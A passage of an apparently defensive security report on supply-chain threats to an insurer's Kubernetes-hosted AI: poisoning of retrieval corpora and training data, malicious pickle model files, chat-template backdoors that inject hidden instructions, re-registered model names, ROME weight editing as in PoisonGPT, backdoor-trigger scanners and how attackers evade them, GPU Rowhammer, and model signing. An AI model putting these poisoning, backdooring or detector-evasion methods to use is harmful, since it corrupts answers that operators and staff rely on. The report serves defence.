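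An operator cannot rely on dilution, though, because later attacks need fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a method that plants only one text per question and still outperforms earlier attacks. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) uses fluent passages that simple filters for odd-sounding text do not reliably catch. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) uses accurate documents that all support the same side of an issue, so fact-checking would not reveal the problem.

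Defences have also improved. The filter in *TRIS* cut the success rate of attacks using five poisoned documents from 66% to 8%. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the same suspicious answer in several retrieved passages. It works best when an attacker has planted many documents and is weaker against the single-document attack. In the tests of *SilentRetrieval*, combining checks on the retrieved passages with limits on how much any one passage can influence the answer protected best.

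More simply, the insurer can keep claimants' letters and policy terms in separate collections and let the model answer questions about cover only from the policy collection, which few people can change. If letters and terms share one database, a letter that asks whether the policy covers a flooded basement and states that it does may rank above the policy terms in a search. Repair is also easier than after training, because deleting the letter stops it from affecting later answers. A model that has already learned from a document does not change when the document is deleted from its training set.

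### No confirmed case through a cluster

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned a production model through a cluster. Oligo found no altered models in the ShadowRay campaigns, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models after the July 2026 intrusion. The numbers in this section come from experiments.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened, because ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. A company that suspects poisoning would have to examine the training data, and may not have kept the version it used. Still, poisoning is slow and uncertain, and criminals like the ShadowRay attackers have quicker ways to make money.

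### What the official guidance recommends

In May 2025, five months before the 250-document result, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers data from development to everyday operation. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it concentrates on three risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift, a gradual change in incoming data that can make a model less accurate.

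The agencies recommend ten steps, starting with checking where data comes from. According to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025), they also advise signing approved changes, tracking the data's origin and using trusted infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review this advice.

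The steps suit a Kubernetes platform well, but each covers only part of the problem.

**Provenance records** show where each item came from, who added it and how the pipeline changed it. They do not stop poisoning, but they make it easier to trace. If the insurer learns that someone has stolen a contractor's account, it can find everything that account added and every model trained on that data. A pipeline can also use the records to limit the influence of risky sources. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or removing comments before training.

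**Versioned and signed datasets** protect data after someone has approved it. The insurer would save a fixed version, calculate a digest of each file and sign the list of digests. Before training starts, the job would check the files against the list and stop if any had changed. The team has to build this check into the job because Kubernetes' admission control normally examines the pod, not the data it will read. A digest recorded when the dataset was made would also expose an image swapped through an expired domain. The check would not detect poisoned letters that were already in the dataset when the insurer approved it, because the signature would still be valid.

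**Separate write permissions** keep an intruder with one stolen credential from controlling the whole process. The worker that collects letters can write to an intake area but not to the approved dataset. A different service copies material into that dataset after review, and the training job can only read it. Labellers cannot approve their own examples, and the signing key stays off the machines that process data. An intruder on a training node, like those in the ShadowRay campaigns, could read the approved data but not alter it at its source. This measure probably gives the most protection for the effort of any here, since cloud storage and Kubernetes already provide the necessary permissions. It doesn't stop poisoned data that arrives through the normal intake and passes review.

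Filtering out the poison is difficult because an attack needs so few documents. If an attacker submits 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain. A filter could probably recognise the gibberish in the original experiment, but the plain technical notes used by Hu and colleagues contain much less for it to detect. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) examines poisoned examples that survive the selection of high-quality text, a step many developers use.

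The most pessimistic results come from Draganov and colleagues, who tested 11 defences that work on the data alone. A language model told exactly how the attack worked found less than 6% of the poisoned examples, and rewriting every answer weakened the attack without reliably stopping it. However, in most of these tests they poisoned the whole dataset, and in the backdoor version they poisoned half of it. A supplier of machine-written training examples could poison that much of a dataset, but an outsider who slips in a few letters could not.

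Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend testing the finished model as well. When they directly questioned models carrying the simple form of the poison, a second model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged 30% of clean models. It did much worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

Because no check on the data catches everything, Hu and colleagues advise operators to limit what an agent can do, for example by running it in a sandbox with few permissions and requiring approval for risky actions. On Kubernetes, an egress rule that lets the agent's pod contact only known addresses would probably stop a backdoor from downloading a program from the attacker's server. It would not stop a backdoor that only changes what the insurer's model tells staff about a claim.

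## Malicious model files on public model hubs

Some model file formats let a file run a program on the machine that loads it, so a malicious file can do harm sooner than poisoned text, which affects a model only through training or retrieval. Anyone can upload such a file to a public hub like Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

### Why loading a model can run a program

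A Python program holds a model in memory as objects, mostly large grids of numbers. To save the model, the program has to turn these objects into a sequence of bytes. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, which PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, adopted as its default.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, which Python carries out in order as it reads the file. Some instructions import a function from Python or an installed library, and others call that function with values stored in the file. A legitimate model needs both, for example to call the PyTorch function that rebuilds a grid of numbers. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains how an attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that runs operating system commands. A pickle file cannot define new functions, but this hardly limits an attacker, because Python has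 a built-in function that runs text as code.

The attacker's code runs while the model file is loading, before anyone uses the model. It has the same permissions as the program that opened the file, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. As Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies, a file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
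2. The header lists each grid's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file.
3. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 two-byte numbers takes up 1,024 × 1,024 × 2 = 2,097,152 bytes, so the header gives its position as 0 to 2,097,152. The loader reads those bytes as numbers and does not run any code from the file. The grids must fill the third part without gaps, which prevents an attacker from hiding another kind of file there. A 100-megabyte limit on the header prevents an oversized one from overwhelming the loader. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an outside audit of the safetensors library, found three medium-severity flaws and no high-severity ones.

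### How common pickle still is

Safetensors is now the hub's default format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories (the hub's folders for models) created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

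*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher share earlier, with pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers popular repositories of any age and the later one covers only new ones. Old models remain in use for years, so the share of all popular models that use pickle is probably still well above 9.3%.

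Kellas and colleagues also report that repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which many loading programs choose when both formats are available. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with no safetensors version, so they are a better guide to how often people still have to load pickle.

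### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, in a case it called nullifAI. Each file began with instructions that opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe.

The hub checks pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source tool that compares the functions a file imports with a list of dangerous ones, without executing the file. PyTorch files are normally ZIP archives, but these two were 7z archives, which is probably why PickleScan missed them. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z files either, so a victim would have had to unpack the model first.

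The pickle data inside was also broken, and its instructions became invalid soon after the malicious part. To test the effect, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote some text to disk. PickleScan flagged it. The researchers then inserted one invalid byte near the end. This time PickleScan reported an error and did not mention the dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the file, but only after writing the text.

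ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to detect dangerous functions in broken files. CNCF lists the case as *nullifAI* in its catalogue of software supply-chain compromises. Neither ReversingLabs nor CNCF names a victim. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a technique, since they did not imitate a popular model.

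A malicious repository found in May 2026 attracted far more attention, reaching the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Victims had to run a script themselves, so infections were probably far fewer than downloads.

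### Why a list of forbidden functions is a weak defence

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more ways to get past PickleScan. JFrog, which sells its own model scanner, reported them in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them that September in version 0.0.31.

Two of the flaws arose because PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently. PickleScan relied on the file's extension, so a plain pickle file with a PyTorch extension caused an error, but PyTorch checked the contents and loaded the file. PickleScan also failed on ZIP archives with an incorrect checksum, a number used to detect damage, while PyTorch ignored the checksum. Rejecting every file that failed to scan, as JFrog advises, would have protected operators against both flaws.

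The other flaw was that PickleScan checked only for the exact names on its list of forbidden modules (collections of Python functions), so it rated a function from a submodule as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

Adding more names to the list helps only a little, because Python and its machine-learning libraries contain a huge number of functions, and some that look harmless can call dangerous ones. An attacker needs only one that the list's maintainers missed. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 functions that an attacker could use, and even the best scanner tested missed up to 89% of them.

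A function's name also doesn't show what a file uses it for. Many YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, use a Python function that is also useful to attackers. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had marked unsafe, most of them YOLO models, and found them all harmless. In a test set consisting mostly of files the hub had not scanned, PickleScan wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless files. People who see that many false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

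The alternative is to allow only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's restricted loader works this way and is now the default. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled had at least one file the loader could not load, and some libraries switch it off to keep their models working. The loader has also had flaws. One disclosed in April 2025 let a model file run code despite the restriction, and *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes another.

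Qin and colleagues propose a scanner, DITTO, that traces how a file uses each suspicious function and uses a language model to assess whether that use looks legitimate. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, the team built the test set itself, and an attacker who knew the method might be able to write a file that misleads the language model. Avoiding pickle is safer than relying on any scanner.

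### Code outside the weights

Besides weights, a model repository has configuration files and may include Python code and a chat template. An attacker can use any of these even if the weights are in safetensors.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains the code for common model designs. A publisher with an unusual design can supply custom Python code along with the weights. Transformers is supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default. Many organisations forbid staff to turn it on.

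**Configuration files.** In 2026, two flaws in Transformers let a model run code with that setting off. Pluto Security found one of them, CVE-2026-4372, which involved an optional feature that downloads faster GPU routines from the hub. An attacker could put the name of their own repository in a field of the model's configuration, and Transformers would download and run that repository's Python code without a warning.

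Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto's report. The public CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" without giving its severity. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Most of those installations were probably not open to attack, because the flaw also required an add-on package called kernels. Pluto counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions while the flaw was unfixed, but only 1.7 million of the add-on. However, Pluto says the add-on is common on GPU servers, which often hold the most valuable credentials. Pluto traces the flaw to version 4.56.0, but *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists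 every version before 5.3.0 as affected.

The second, simpler flaw affected how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded one type of model, LightGlue. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration, so an attacker could give their own code permission to run.

Unit 42 reported similar problems in January 2026 in three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and a team including Apple researchers. Although two of the libraries load weights only from safetensors files, all three passed settings from the model to Hydra, a tool that creates program components from a written description. The developers expected the description to name one of their own components, but Hydra would call any Python function the description named. All three libraries now have fixes. Unit 42 had seen no attacks by December 2025, but it had counted almost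 50 libraries that rely on Hydra in some way and are used by models on the hub.

Hydra's developers responded with a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 found it easy to evade by referring to a forbidden function under another name. NVIDIA's fix is stronger because it resolves each name to the function it refers to and checks that function against a list of permitted ones.

A chat template is a small program that runs on every request and arranges the conversation in the form the model expects. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

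In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to the chat templates of 18 models. The models worked normally unless a user's message contained a chosen phrase, in which case the template inserted hidden instructions before the conversation. Some instructions reduced the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and others made the models insert the attacker's web links in more than 80% of attempts.

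This backdoor is in the model's chat template, so it needs no poisoned training data or changed weights. The hub's automated scans did not detect it. A filter that checks users' messages would also miss it, because the instructions come from the template. Sandboxing the template prevents it from running commands on the machine, as an earlier flaw in a model-serving library had allowed, but the template can still add text to the model's prompt.

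An operator can compare the template with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates among 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so this is manageable.

### Taking over an abandoned model name

Programs usually request a model by publisher name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025) that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again. They could then upload a different model under the same publisher and model names, and programs that still used those names would download it.

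If a publisher deletes its account on the hub, programs that request its models by name fail until someone re-registers the account name, and the failures might alert the programs' owners. There might be no such warning if the publisher transfers a model to another account before deleting its own, for example after a company merger, because the hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests return the attacker's model.

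Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offered models from the hub. In Google's Vertex AI catalogue, they found models whose publishers no longer existed, registered one of their names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Deploying the model gave them access to the container running it, which had limited access within Google Cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the model's endpoint, and with them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed their malicious models after the tests.

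Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now checks its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks deployment of those models. The researchers reported that the underlying risk remained, and they described no case of a criminal using the method.

### When a serving pod downloads the model

Suppose the insurer gives its inference server the name of a model on the hub, and the server downloads the newest version each time a pod starts. If an attacker takes over that name, the attack could unfold like this:

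1. A node fails overnight, and Kubernetes starts a replacement pod. Admission control approves the pod because the inference server's container image has not changed.
2. The server downloads the attacker's model from the hub.
3. As the server loads the model, the attacker's program runs inside the container.
4. The program reads the pod's environment variables, any Secrets available to it and its service account token, and sends them out.
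5. Each new pod that Kubernetes starts repeats the process.

Nobody at the insurer has deployed anything. Pods that were already running still have the old model, so staff may get different answers depending on which pod receives their question.

A malicious container image would have much the same effect, since its program would run with the same permissions. An image can also exploit a flaw such as NVIDIAScape while the runtime is still preparing the container, which a model loaded later cannot do in the same way. But operators have better tools for controlling images than for controlling model files.

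| Protection | Container image | Model downloaded at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed digest | The pod's description can specify one, and the node checks the download | The server can request a fixed version, but many programs ask for the newest |
| Private registry | The cluster can reject images from anywhere else | Possible, but common libraries contact the public hub by default |
| Scanning | Finds known vulnerabilities in the software inside | Finds suspicious functions in pickle files, but often misses templates and configuration |
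| Admission control | Can check the image's source, digest and signature | Normally does not cover files downloaded after the container starts |

Using fixed versions is the easiest practice to carry over, and Saraf and Balassiano recommend it as protection against re-registered names. Container images also need fixed versions, because a publisher can move a tag such as "latest" to another image. However, a fixed revision does not cover cases like CVE-2026-4372, where the configuration pointed to a second repository whose code the attacker could change at any time.

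A private registry also works for models if the operator checks each one before copying it. Cloudsmith, which sells such registries, gives an example in *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* of a rule that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan did not mark as safe. This would stop files that the scanner could not read, but it would also block many harmless ones. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result in Qin and colleagues' study, 2,998 were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so the rule would reject about a third.

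Operators can also package the model in the format used for container images and store it in the container registry. Recent versions of Kubernetes can mount such a package in a pod as read-only files. The pod specification then includes the model's location and digest, so admission control can check them before the pod starts. Operators may need to extend their admission rules, which often cover only the images that containers run from. They also have to move and store very large packages. Packaging a model this way does not remove malicious code from a pickle file.

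If the insurer cannot avoid using a pickle file, it could handle the file in two jobs. The first would download the file without opening it. The second would load it and convert it to safetensors in a sandbox with no credentials or network access, so any malware that ran would have nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The insurer would then review the configuration and template, record digests of all the files and copy the files to its own storage. The serving pods would read the model from there, and an egress rule would block them from contacting the hub.

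## PoisonGPT: altered weights that pass benchmarks, and what model signing proves

A model file that contains no malicious code can still do harm if someone has altered its weights. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a language model that answered most questions normally but named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon.

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and edited that one fact. They then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model's page said it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril admitted what it had done.

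PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and no victim is known. Mithril also had a commercial interest, since it was developing a tool to prove where a model came from. The edit to the model is harder to defend against than the fake name. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so a victim would have had to overlook the missing letter.

### How to edit one fact

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published research method. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it while studying where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

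A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each token separately using two large grids of weights, called matrices. The researchers gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal representation of the subject, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that mattered most came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, as the model processed the last token of the subject's name.

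ROME therefore treats the second feed-forward matrix, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject (the key, k) goes in, and a list that represents what the model recalls about the subject (the value, v) comes out. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. The program runs the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name, and averages the numbers that reach the matrix at the last token.
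2. Find a new value. The program searches for an output that makes the model complete the sentence with the false answer, while limiting changes to the model's general idea of the subject.
3. Change the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, describes the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying the new matrix by k cancels the divisor and gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, the value the attacker wanted. For a key unrelated to k, the added term is close to zero, so the model's other answers hardly change.

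In GPT-J, ROME edits a matrix in layer 6 by default, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). That matrix has about 67 million weights (4,096 × 16,384), roughly 1% of the model. The attacker doesn't need poisoned documents or a new training run. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME with 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

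### Why scans and accuracy tests miss the edit

ROME adds no software or functions to a model, so scanners that look for known vulnerabilities or suspicious functions will not detect the edit. The edited file has the same format and size as the original, and the same program loads it.

An accuracy test runs the model, but only on the questions it contains. Huynh and Hardouin compared PoisonGPT with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit had no side effects, since it comes from one benchmark on an unrelated subject. But a broader test would not help much in detecting the edit. If one question in 10,000 concerned the moon landing, getting it wrong would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points.

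The insurer could write its own questions about the facts that matter most to it, such as what its policies exclude, and ask them whenever the model changes. That would catch an edit to one of those facts, but an attacker could alter a fact the questions don't cover.

An operator who has the original file can easily detect the edit, because the digests differ and comparing the weights shows one changed matrix. An edit can also leave traces that are detectable without the original. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict the inserted answer from the edited matrix. Its predictions were correct for 97.6% of ROME edits to GPT-J and 91.2% of ROME edits to a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B.

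They could also undo many edits by splitting the matrix into components and removing the strongest, which tend to carry the edit. This restored the original answer for up to 80% of the edits to GPT-J, but only 63% of those to Qwen2.5-7B. The method that identifies the inserted answer assumes the matrix has been edited, and its developers trained it on hundreds of similar edits. They report that the components can also help distinguish edited matrices from unedited ones. An attacker who changes the model by ordinary fine-tuning would not necessarily leave the same pattern.

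### Searching for an unknown trigger

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester also has to guess the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the details:

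1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
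4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that adds security flaws to code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

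The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 83% of 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT.

The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with 2.7 million models, even a 1% error rate could produce about 27,000 false alarms. The researchers had also made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using only two kinds of backdoor.

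Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one of several defences. The scanner would probably not have detected PoisonGPT, which had no separate trigger and no poisoned training examples for the model to reproduce.

Detection is particularly weak against triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. They tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the full procedure, but the later steps would have had little to work with. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded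 with simple examples but failed in more realistic settings.

A method from November 2026 looks for backdoors by analyzing a model's weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million weights each. The researchers then acted as an attacker who knew about the method. They kept the backdoor out of the layers it examined and filled those layers with other changes, and the method found none of 16 triggers. In the eight models where those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

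Attackers may also stop using poisoned training examples and write backdoors directly into a model's weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites several recent papers on this method. Two researchers from the Microsoft scanner project co-wrote one of them, about reprogramming a model's dormant neurons. The scanner's first step may not work on a model with this kind of backdoor, because a model that wasn't trained on poisoned examples has none to reproduce.

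The insurer should therefore reject a flagged model until someone has investigated it, but should not treat a clean scan as proof that a model is safe.

### Changing weights in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also change the copy of the model that the inference server has loaded into memory, without altering the file. Rowhammer attacks do this by rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells in a memory chip. Each cell stores a bit as a small electrical charge, and the repeated reads make charge leak from nearby rows, which flips some of their bits.

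Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show it working on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attack could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory it targeted, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

The damage depends on which bit flips. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. Ignoring the sign, the value is:

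value = 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.015625, or 2⁻⁶, has a stored exponent of 9 (01001 in binary) and a fraction of 0. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to 25 (11001), so the weight becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is 65,536 times too large. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight by 0.1%, to about 0.01564. A model adds up many small products at each step, so one enormous weight can outweigh the rest and corrupt the output of every later layer.

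Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips changed the first bit of an exponent, and either one cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 categories. The most accurate model, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% to 0.02% in the worst case. The other two flips changed fraction bits and had almost no effect. The researchers tried up to 50 different weights per model, which took about half an hour.

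The attacker and the victim must share a GPU. Kubernetes operators can arrange this with time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the GPU while their data stays in its memory. The victim must also use memory-management software that quickly reuses freed space, so that the attacker can steer the model's weights onto a vulnerable spot. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

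The attack also depended on error-correcting code (ECC) being off, as it often is by default on GPUs like the A6000. ECC stores extra check bits that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. It slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% in the researchers' tests and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn ECC on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

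That advice lasted about a year. Three later attacks, GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer, changed the tables a GPU uses to find its data, and used them to take over the host. ECC was still an effective defence because bit flips were rare. GPUHammer caused 16 per gigabyte on the A6000, and GDDRHammer, which caused the most of the three, caused 758.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the number of flips to more than 114,000 on the same GPU, mainly by reading the rows next to the target far more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, where ECC can correct only one. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU.

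With ECC on, the researchers also gained root on the host of that A6000. When three bits flip together, ECC can "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. When two bits flip, ECC reports an error, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds. That is long enough to complete the attack if the host doesn't restrict which parts of its memory the GPU can reach. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

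The GPUThor paper shows bit flips on four types of workstation GPU, but the attack gained root access with error correction (ECC) enabled only on the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. They found no flips on the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type in NVIDIA's main data-centre models. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gained root with ECC enabled on all four workstation GPUs.

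NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which runs a shared computing network for researchers, operators should combine ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which host memory a device can reach. They should also watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. The IOMMU blocks the two-flip version of the attack, but the three-flip version worked even with the IOMMU on.

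Nobody appears to have reported a criminal Rowhammer attack on a GPU. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, found none earlier in 2026, but the GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November. The bit flips in GPUHammer damaged models so badly that their owners would soon notice. A ROME edit changes millions of weights in a coordinated way, and scattered flips would be very hard to use to reproduce it. Subtler damage may still be possible, since Lin and colleagues cite research on removing a language model's safety limits with at most 25 chosen flips.

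The insurer can avoid sharing GPUs with other customers. If it has to share, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate sections of memory, which prevents the attack in *GPUHammer*.

### How model signing works

Since tests of a finished model miss so much, operators also need a way to check that it is the one its maker released. A digital signature allows this. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. For a model, the process has five steps:

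1. The signing program calculates a digest of each file in the model's folder, including the configuration and chat template.
2. It writes the name and digest of every file in a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model.
4. It can record the signature in a public log, where later changes to the record would be detectable.
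5. Before a pod loads the weights, a verifier checks the signature, recalculates the digests and compares them with the manifest. If they don't match, the pod does not start.

Sigstore, an open-source project, provides tools for this. Signers don't have to keep a long-lived key. They log in with an existing account, such as a work account, and receive a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the verifier then specifies the expected signer and the service that must have confirmed the signer's identity.

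In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) announced a common specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. OMS works with models of any format and size, and with either Sigstore identities or ordinary keys. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the project added OMS to two model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle.

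Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks signed models, which Kubernetes admission control normally does not do. When someone creates a pod, the add-on inserts an init container that verifies the model before the pod's other containers start. The operator sets the expected identity or public key in a separate Kubernetes object.

These tools are still in early development. Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller* describes the add-on as a proof of concept, and the package listing for version 1.1.1 of the signing program, from October 2025, labelled it "alpha".

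The add-on also leaves gaps that an operator has to close. It checks only files that are in place before the inference server starts, so it does not cover models that the server downloads itself. If the files stay writable, an intruder can replace them after the check but before the server loads them, much as one of the NVIDIA toolkit flaws allowed. If the server crashes and Kubernetes restarts only that container, the init container does not run again to recheck the files. Mounting the verified files as read-only helps, but it does not stop someone with root on the node.

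A signature shows who signed a model and that the files have not changed since, but not that the model's answers are true. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. A verifier set to accept only EleutherAI would have rejected it.

### Four attackers

Suppose the insurer signs its model after training and verifies it whenever a pod starts.

An attacker with write access to the storage bucket uses ROME to change the model's answers about flood cover. The model's digest no longer matches the one in the signed manifest, so the pod does not start. The attacker could replace the manifest and signature too, but the new signature would come from the wrong identity. The identity check works only if the insurer keeps the expected identity outside the bucket. The attacker could still restore an older model that the insurer had signed, perhaps one with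 a known fault, unless the insurer also specifies which version to load.

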